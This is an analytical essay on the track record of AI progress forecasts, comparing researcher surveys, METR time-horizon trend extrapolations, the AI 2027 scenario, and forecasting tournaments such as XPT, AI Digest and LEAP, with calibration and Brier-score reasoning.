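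A missed deadline also counts the same whether the event comes six months late or never. Todd reviewed company leaders' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found them only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This finding is compatible with a record of missed deadlines, because a forecaster who is always slightly early can miss every deadline and still be more useful than one whose dates are decades too late.

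Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code shows that a milestone can also be a poor measure of what matters. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in late 2025 that the prediction had not come true. AI was probably already writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff added to the company's software, but the staff estimated that it made them only 20–40% faster. Even if the share had reached 90%, it would have been weak evidence that AI was greatly speeding up research.

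Anthropic's most important dated prediction is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described the idea in an October 2024 essay. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks, with enough computing power available to run millions of copies.

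The prediction came without resolution criteria, so Redwood Research proposed some. Under these criteria, powerful AI should be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, the remote part of scientific research in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is clearly false. Automated AI research is the most useful test because people inside the companies should be able to judge it fairly easily.

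Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance, mainly because it required much faster progress than the trends implied. For the prediction to stay on schedule, AI would have to make Anthropic's research engineers about five times as fast by September 2026 and automate nearly all their work by December. Extrapolating the task-length trend gave a 50% time horizon of only 16 hours by the end of 2026.

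Progress since then has been faster than that trend, and leading models reached a horizon of about a work week by November on METR's updated tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. These figures cover overall progress, so they can't be compared directly with the fivefold speed-up for engineers.

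Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the one who expected this soonest had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected the full automation of their own job to take 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied.

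If the AI researcher arrives in the autumn of 2027, Anthropic's prediction will probably count as false under Redwood Research's deadline, though it would have been far closer than the survey was. A single result will also be weak evidence of whether Anthropic was well calibrated. Anthropic never gave a probability, and Redwood Research assumed about 50%. At 50%, Anthropic's Brier score will be 0.25 whether or not the prediction comes true. Redwood Research's score will be 0.88 if it does and 0.004 if it doesn't.

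### Why the record is hard to read

Researchers' forecasts look too slow and company leaders' too fast, partly because researchers chose more distant dates. A milestone predicted for the end of the year can arrive years late but at most months early. One predicted for 2054 may already have arrived, decades early, but nobody can show that such a prediction was too optimistic until after 2054.

This bias can make even well-calibrated forecasters look wrong. Suppose researchers had given each of 100 milestones a median date of 2054 and a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2026. If they were well calibrated, about five would have happened by now, each some 28 years before its median. Someone who graded only those five would conclude that the researchers had predicted dates that were far too late. The other 95 would not have been graded yet, including any that won't happen until 2100.

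A fair test of the forecasts also counts the milestones that haven't happened, and compares the share that were reached with the probabilities researchers gave. If they gave each of 100 milestones a 5% chance, five successes would match the forecast, while 20 would be strong evidence that they had underestimated the pace of progress. For the open mathematics problem, the median forecast of 2054 doesn't show how likely respondents thought a solution by 2026 was, and the forecast was as bad as it looks only if they thought it very unlikely.

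The 2016 survey now allows a fairer test. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Independent judges could grade all 20, including the milestones that weren't met, rather than only the surprises. The forecasts for human-level AI will take much longer to check. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. It didn't arrive, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect that outcome nine times out of ten.

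Even 20 graded milestones would provide less evidence than 20 independent ones, because their errors are correlated. AI's progress in mathematics, for example, made both the Putnam forecast and the open-problem forecast wrong. If each pair of *n* errors has a correlation of *ρ*, the errors provide as much information about the average error as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With 20 milestones and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two.

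Surveying more people doesn't correct errors they share. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, which gave a much more precise estimate of what AI researchers believed. But the respondents had read many of the same papers and seen the same systems, so they could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

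## How accurate have trend forecasts been?

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a forecasting contest with the company Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on four benchmarks by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These were their combined forecasts for June 2022 and the results:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
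|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (the 57-subject knowledge test) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool the AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters' largest error was on the MATH benchmark. The best score was 6.9% when the contest began, and they didn't expect AI to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model passed it three years earlier. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.6 in under a year, almost four times the 0.7 they predicted. Steinhardt concluded that AI's abilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected, but that its robustness to deliberate attacks was advancing more slowly than they expected.

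MATH was only a few months old in August 2021, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extend and relied on judgment. METR's time horizon has a record going back to 2019. Forecasters can fit a curve to that record and extend it, or they can adjust the curve for changes they expect.

### The seven-month trend

In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of 59 minutes. METR had also noticed that the doubling time since 2024 might be nearer four months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, points out that this estimate rested on only six models. The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

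| Model | Months later | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1 h 41 min | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2 h 24 min | 4 h 41 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.5 | 3 h 4 min | 7 h 13 min | about 12 h |
| Best models in METR's November 2026 update | 21 | about 8 h | about 37 h | about 40 h |

The figure for Opus 4.5 comes from AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. The last row uses the horizon Faisal reported, about a work week, and some of the models came out before November.

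By November 2026, the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of five. It predicted a 40-hour horizon in the spring of 2028, about 17 months too late. The four-month forecast was close throughout, except for Opus 4.6. METR's figure for that model was probably too high, and METR's alternative estimate of about 8 hours 20 minutes may be better.

METR changed its tasks twice during this period, which makes the comparison less exact. The first change can't explain much of the miss, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the enlarged suite in January 2026, the new horizons were generally within the old confidence intervals. The November suite's longer, more open-ended tasks make the 40-hour figure harder to compare with the earlier ones.

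### Long-run rate or recent rate?

Forecasters faced the same choice again in January 2026, when METR's revised chart gave three doubling times, depending on which models the fit included. Extending each one from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, gives these forecasts for November 20:

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 h |
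| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 h |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 89 h |

The middle rate came closest to predicting the 40 hours that METR measured. The long-run rate was too slow by a factor of two, and the most recent rate was too fast by about the same factor.

The long-run rate uses more models and is less sensitive to an error in any one measurement, but it is slow to reflect a change in how developers build AI. The recent rate reflects such a change quickly, but a few unusually good models can make it look as if the trend has changed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had earlier seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, and such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's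 horizon was less than a third of that, and Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours in February 2026.

One reason to distrust the recent rate was that METR's scale might have produced part of the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between two and 30 minutes. The best horizons passed through this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the fast growth then may have required little improvement in AI. This can't explain the growth since, because difficulty rises steadily with task length beyond 30 minutes, at least up to the length of the longest old tasks.

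Other metrics also support a real acceleration. Epoch AI found one in three of the four metrics it examined. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. The fourth tests models without external tools, which has not been a focus of recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before models learned to reason at length, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change. The faster rate may therefore apply only to work that is easy to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

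The measured growth rate also depends on the reliability level. The best 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, to about 1 hour 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a doubling every 5.3 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 3.3 months between the same two models. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* argued that after o3 the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower trend. However, METR's usual curve exaggerates the gap between strong models' 50% and 80% horizons, so at least part of the difference comes from the method.

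### Cotra's forecast and its retraction

Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the figure only slightly because the recent rate might be faster. Going from five hours to 24 in 13 months requires a doubling time of about 5.8 months, much closer to the long-run rate than to the recent one.

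Cotra retracted the forecast within weeks because of Opus 4.6, relying less on the 12-hour estimate than on individual results. According to Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and so raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

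Cotra was right that the January forecast was too low, but may have overcorrected. The November result was about 40 hours, compared with a median of 24 hours in the January forecast and a revised guess of at least 100 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the longest will be about 52 hours at the end of December, about twice the January median and half the low end of the revised guess. That would also be above the January forecast's 80th percentile of about 40 hours, so the original range was probably too low, but not drastically.

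This comparison may make the revised guess look less accurate than it was. Cotra was predicting performance on the kinds of tasks in METR's suite at the time, and doubted that METR could make enough long tasks to measure that performance. The best models' horizon on those older kinds of tasks could be longer than the 40 hours measured on the November suite.

### Exponential or S-curve?

Cotra and METR disagreed with the original forecast about the speed of growth, but not about its shape. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth was already slowing. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was June 6, 2025.

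The equation for their curve is *h* = *L*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *h* is the time horizon, *t* is the release date, *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth and *t*₀ is the inflection point. Long before *t*₀, the curve is almost identical to the exponential *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves this exponential unchanged, so early data can't show where the ceiling is.

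One reason METR did not use an S-curve is that it had seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the curve's ceiling. METR also compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, which rises ever faster toward infinity at a fixed date. The exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than either.

Ge and colleagues replied that the slowdown was visible, because horizons measured in minutes had risen in roughly a straight line, like the middle of an S-curve, since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their curve typically missed by about 5 minutes and METR's exponential by about 18 (mean squared errors of 27 and 340).

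But the two fits weight errors differently. METR minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in minutes. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, so even a tenfold error there has almost no effect on their curve, and the few newest models largely determine its shape. The S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

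Later measurements are a better test of the S-curve, and they exceed its implied ceiling. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is around June 2025. The best horizons at that time were 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, so the implied ceiling is about 3 hours 20 minutes. On December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR published a horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models in the fit. Opus 4.6 was also above the ceiling, even on METR's lowest alternative estimate (5 hours 20 minutes), and November's models were at about 12 times the ceiling.

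Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, in which the base language model and training in step-by-step reasoning each follow their own S-curve and multiply each other's effects. When the base model's progress slows, reasoning can keep the horizon growing for a while, so a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. They proved that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially before the first inflection point and levels off after the last.

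The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base-model component and June 2026 for the reasoning component. The forecast was close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then leveled off. Each component can at most double after its inflection point, so the horizon could grow less than fourfold from its July level. The seven-month trend was at about five hours in July, which puts the ceiling below about 20 hours, half the horizon of November's models.

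The evidence since February therefore favors METR on the shape of the curve, though an exponential with a constant seven-month doubling time also failed. Ge and colleagues presented their model as a plausible alternative and thought continued exponential growth was plausible too. Their model could still be right only in its claim that growth will level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. But they did not say how to recognize a breakthrough, so if growth continues, someone can always credit a new one. Nobody can score the claim until "breakthrough" is defined.

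### Grading AI 2027

Some forecasts assume that progress will speed up. AI 2027, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI development month by month through 2027, with AI systems increasingly automating AI research. It includes enough numbers for the group to check its forecast against what happens.

In early 2026, they graded the predictions for 2025. They gave each quantitative prediction a multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means progress was half as fast. They averaged the multipliers within categories such as computing power, then combined the categories. The result was about 0.65, so a year of actual progress equaled roughly eight months in the scenario.

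The average depends on how the predictions are weighted. With equal weights, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so these probably came closer than the others. The authors preferred the lower figure because they considered the other categories more informative about the pace of AI.

Two measures of programming ability fell well short of the AI 2027 scenario's predictions. In *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, and commenters compared them with the scenario. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, would rise from about 64% to 85% by the end of August 2025. The actual score was 75%, about half of the predicted gain. One of the scenario's graphs showed the 80% time horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes, and even Opus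 4.6, in February 2026, reached little more than an hour.

The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace. As they had expected, AI agents that run errands on the web attracted few users, while coding agents became useful to professionals. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. These verdicts are less reliable than the numerical ones because the authors graded their own predictions without resolution criteria.

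*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. If both estimates measure progress since April 2025, progress must have been faster in 2026 than in 2025. A pace of 65% over the first nine months and 80% over the full 16.5 months would mean that progress between the two estimates was about as fast as the scenario predicted.

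By November, some people thought reality was ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic as several months ahead of it. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's own capability index and had no decisive evidence of the cause. The comparison covers only the acceleration of research at one company, so it doesn't conflict with a grade below 1 across many measures.

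AI 2027's forecasts look much less accurate when compared with data on everyday work. Naam found that the original scenario's 80% horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. AI 2027 may therefore have slightly overestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks and greatly overestimated how fast it would improve at doing reliable work in a company, though the internal figures come from messier tasks than those used for the scenario.

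### A backtest of the capability index

Researchers can test a mechanical forecast without waiting for new results by running a backtest, in which they hide the recent data, fit the trend to the rest and see how well it predicts what was hidden. Ho and colleagues backtested their capability index by extending the trend in the best models' scores from the start of September 2024. The trend slightly underestimated the following year's scores.

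They chose that date because it was the worst case, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Every model that set a record on the index after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but one backtest can't show how the method usually performs.

A small error on the index also becomes a larger error in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues converted capability *C* into a time horizon in minutes with the formula e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), so an error of 0.1 units, less than a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, changes the horizon by about 45%.

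The same formula gives a forecast that later results can test. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a capability of 2.65, and the trend at the end of 2025 was 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the best models would reach 3.36 by November 20, 2026. That converts to a horizon of about 41 hours, and METR measured about 40. The close agreement is partly luck, since uncertainty in the trend alone gives a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 73 hours.

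Ho and colleagues also tested whether the index could be used to detect a change in the trend. The best fit had a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, so a forecaster who switched to a faster rate every time the method reported one would often be wrong.

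### How errors grow with time

Most of the long-run forecasts were too low because they assumed slower growth than occurred, and this kind of error compounds. If a metric doubles every *d* months and a forecaster assumes *D*, the forecast after *t* months is off by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*D*). With a true doubling time of four months and an assumed one of seven, this factor doubles about every nine months.

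The seven-month trend fits this pattern. Its forecasts were too low by a factor of 1.4 after five months, 2.0 after nine and 5.1 after 21. The exception is Opus 4.6 at 11.5 months, where the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.9, or 2.7 using METR's alternative estimate.

The forecasts that were too high mostly assumed that growth would speed up further, as AI 2027 did, or relied on a short run of recent results, as the 89-day doubling time did. Human judgment did not reliably improve on the mechanical forecasts. The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were much too cautious, and Cotra first adjusted the trend too little and then perhaps too much.

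A constant rate based on two or three years of data did best, but this is weak evidence for a general rule. Nearly all of these forecasts cover the same few years and the same acceleration in 2024, so together they are close to a single test. If growth had slowed in 2026, the long-run rate would have seemed better.

A forecaster who can't tell which rate will hold should give a range that widens quickly. Doubling times of 89 and 196 days produce forecasts that differ by a factor of nearly five after one year, 22 after two years, and more than 100 after three.

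## What happened when the same people forecast both?

The milestone and trend forecasts in the last two sections came from different people in different years, so comparing their errors is a poor way to find out which kind of question is easier to forecast. In a few studies, the same group answered both kinds at about the same time. These studies allow a fairer comparison, although that was not their purpose.

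### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. The organizers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

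Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
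| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three rows presumably give the chance that forecasters assigned to a score at least as high as the one AI reached, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. This figure is 50% when the result equals a forecaster's median. The experts' 43.5% for QuALITY is therefore close to ideal, while the superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to an MMLU score at least as high as the actual one.

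For the Olympiad, participants forecast the year AI would first win gold, so 2.3% is the chance they gave of that happening by 2025. The four rows are comparable in that each shows how far toward the fast end of the forecast the result fell. Both groups underestimated AI on all four.

The Olympiad figure is the lowest in both columns, but this doesn't show that milestones are harder to forecast. The benchmark questions were set to be graded on fixed dates, whatever the scores. Organizers could grade the Olympiad question in 2025 only because AI had already won, so it has the same bias toward early surprises as the surveys of AI researchers.

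Brier scores don't solve this problem. If the Olympiad question had been whether AI would win gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. An analyst could also turn the MATH question into a yes/no question about whether AI would reach the score it did reach, but the answer would always be yes. Even a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given that a 50% chance and scored 0.25, the same as someone who knew nothing.

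The same participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. These were numeric forecasts, like those for the benchmarks, but they overestimated progress instead of underestimating it.

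Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, even though the experts had done better on the AI tests. Taken individually, forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, so this result doesn't show that they would do well on fast-moving AI benchmarks.

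### The AI Digest survey for 2025

From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025. Its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or X posts. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

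They forecast the best score on five benchmarks. The last column shows how much of the actual gain the median respondent foresaw:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
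| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code that METR supplies and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts, so the scores are not percentages.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written for their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents expected the test to be hard and had not extended the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might look like evidence that the companies' models could carry out cyberattacks.

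The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% was so accurate because it combined earlier forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high.

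Some of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the result come from rather different tests.

The same respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas. The company rated each area low, medium, high or critical under its safety policy at the time.

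| Risk area | Rise in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Annulled | None |

AI Digest annulled the persuasion question because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. The other three scores average 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

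That average is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. If an event's true probability is *p*, someone who forecasts exactly *p* should expect a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). For probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, the expected average is 0.23, because forecasts so close to 50% don't score very well on average even when they are exactly right. The annulled question could also have changed whether the respondents did better or worse than always answering 50%, since their average would have been 0.28 if OpenAI had raised the persuasion level and 0.23 if it hadn't.

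The largest error was on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many respondents argued that the first would be hard, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they underestimated how much models would help people with little training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

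These questions also depended on OpenAI's decisions. One, whose wording Metaculus' *OpenAI flags medium AI cybersecurity risk by 2025* reproduces, resolved yes if OpenAI reported a system with a "pre-mitigation" score (its score before any safeguards) of medium or higher. A respondent who correctly predicted what AI could do could therefore still misjudge what OpenAI would announce. Benchmark forecasters had a similar problem, as the Cybench explanations show, but outsiders can often run a benchmark themselves.

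The share of a gain and a Brier score can't be compared directly, but calibration gives a rough common measure. If forecasters are well calibrated, results should exceed their median half the time. The benchmark results did so four times out of five, and the chance of at least four is 19% if the results are independent. All three settled risk questions resolved yes, which had a 12% chance on the respondents' own figures (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). In both cases AI progressed somewhat faster than the median respondent expected, but neither result is unusual enough to show that one form was harder to forecast than the other.

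### LEAP's forecasts and outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute began its LEAP panel in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, who answer new questions every month. They include professors of computer science and economics, staff of leading AI companies and policy researchers. Many of their questions run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already overtaken some of the answers:

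| Question | Experts' forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Will models saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030? | 23% of experts expected it | Best score of 94% by September 2026 |
| What will be the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026? | Median of 14% | At least 33% |
| What will be the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026? | Median of 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
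| Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030? | 20% chance | Riemann hypothesis proved with AI in November 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert surveyed between November 20 and December 20, 2025 didn't expect an AI model to score 33% on it until the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

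One reader pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five correct answers. When the experts made their forecasts, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The experts were still wrong by years, but the difference between 14% and 33% is only three correct answers.

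LEAP asked the Millennium Prize question in a round that ran from August 18 to September 15, 2025, with 277 experts taking part (*Wave 2*, 2025). AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports forecasts of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The wording allowed human help, so the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis should count even though a mathematician guided the AI. If the organizers resolve both questions because of that proof, the same experts will receive a Brier score of 0.64 for their 2030 forecast and 0.16 for their 2040 one.

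The FrontierMath and Millennium Prize questions are useful to compare because both are about mathematics, but the first tracked a benchmark score and the second asked about an event. The experts predicted much slower progress than occurred on both, so changing the form of the question didn't prevent them from misjudging the subject. The 23% is a share of experts, not a probability, so it can't be scored in the same way as the 20%.

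Todd, who had joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed these and other forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had done a little better. Todd's own record was similar. Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most panelists expected, but the best score had already passed 40% by the end of 2025. Todd had also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026. Todd did better on the 80% time horizon, forecasting six hours for the same date, which still seemed on track in October.

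Todd blames the slow forecasts on two errors: assuming that progress would fall partway back to its pre-2024 rate, and treating equal gains in percentage points as equal progress. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts after that. Both errors concern how to extend a trend, so they would also affect a milestone forecast derived from the same trend.

The timing of the review made it easier to find forecasts that were too low than forecasts that were too high. A best score can only rise, so it can pass a year-end forecast in April, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until December. For example, Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high, but it was still unresolved in October.

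### One metric asked both ways

LEAP is also a rare case where the same people answered both forms of question about the same metric. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year and the year in which an AI would reach a horizon of eight hours. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts.

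The first answer implies a rate of growth. To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in just over eight months, as the median expert expected, the horizon has to double about every seven months. If it kept doing so, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The table makes the same calculation for each group:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours reached if that rate continued | Median year given for eight hours |
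|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

All three groups expected the horizon to grow by nearly the same amount in 2026, but their dates for when it would reach eight hours spanned nine years. The public's two forecasts are consistent only if the doubling time lengthens from eight months to about seven years. The experts' forecasts require it to lengthen to about three years.

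The form of the question probably affected people's answers. Some panelists may have expected such a slowdown, and medians of separate questions don't have to match exactly, but it is hard to see why so many members of the public would expect growth to nearly stop just after the year they were forecasting. Someone who forecasts a number for December can start from the current 1.5 hours, while someone who names a year has no such starting point. The AI Impacts surveys found a similar effect, with dates 17 years apart depending on whether researchers named a year or gave probabilities for fixed periods.

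The numeric forecasts look more accurate so far, but they were also too low. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published the horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which was already above the public's year-end median and close to the other two. Panelists who answered after that could have known about it, which would have made the forecast easier. The date forecasts can't be scored yet, although the experts' median of 2030 would require much slower progress than the panel's forecasts for 2026 implied.

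### Form or subject?

According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2025 survey, forecasters were mostly right about benchmark scores and had mixed results on everything else. But the benchmark and risk questions differed in subject as well as form, and results on the survey's other two questions show that subject matters a great deal. The survey therefore doesn't establish that trend metrics are easier to forecast than milestones.

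Both questions asked for a number. One was about the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, projected from their current sales. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A better starting point would not have fixed the forecast, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

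The other question was what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected it to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it reached only 0.625%. Respondents had expected about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual public concern. Both forecasts were less accurate than those for the benchmarks, which suggests that asking for a number does not by itself make a question easy to forecast.

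Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, these ranges contained the result about 81% of the time on average, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Respondents therefore judged their uncertainty about the benchmarks fairly well but were overconfident about revenue.

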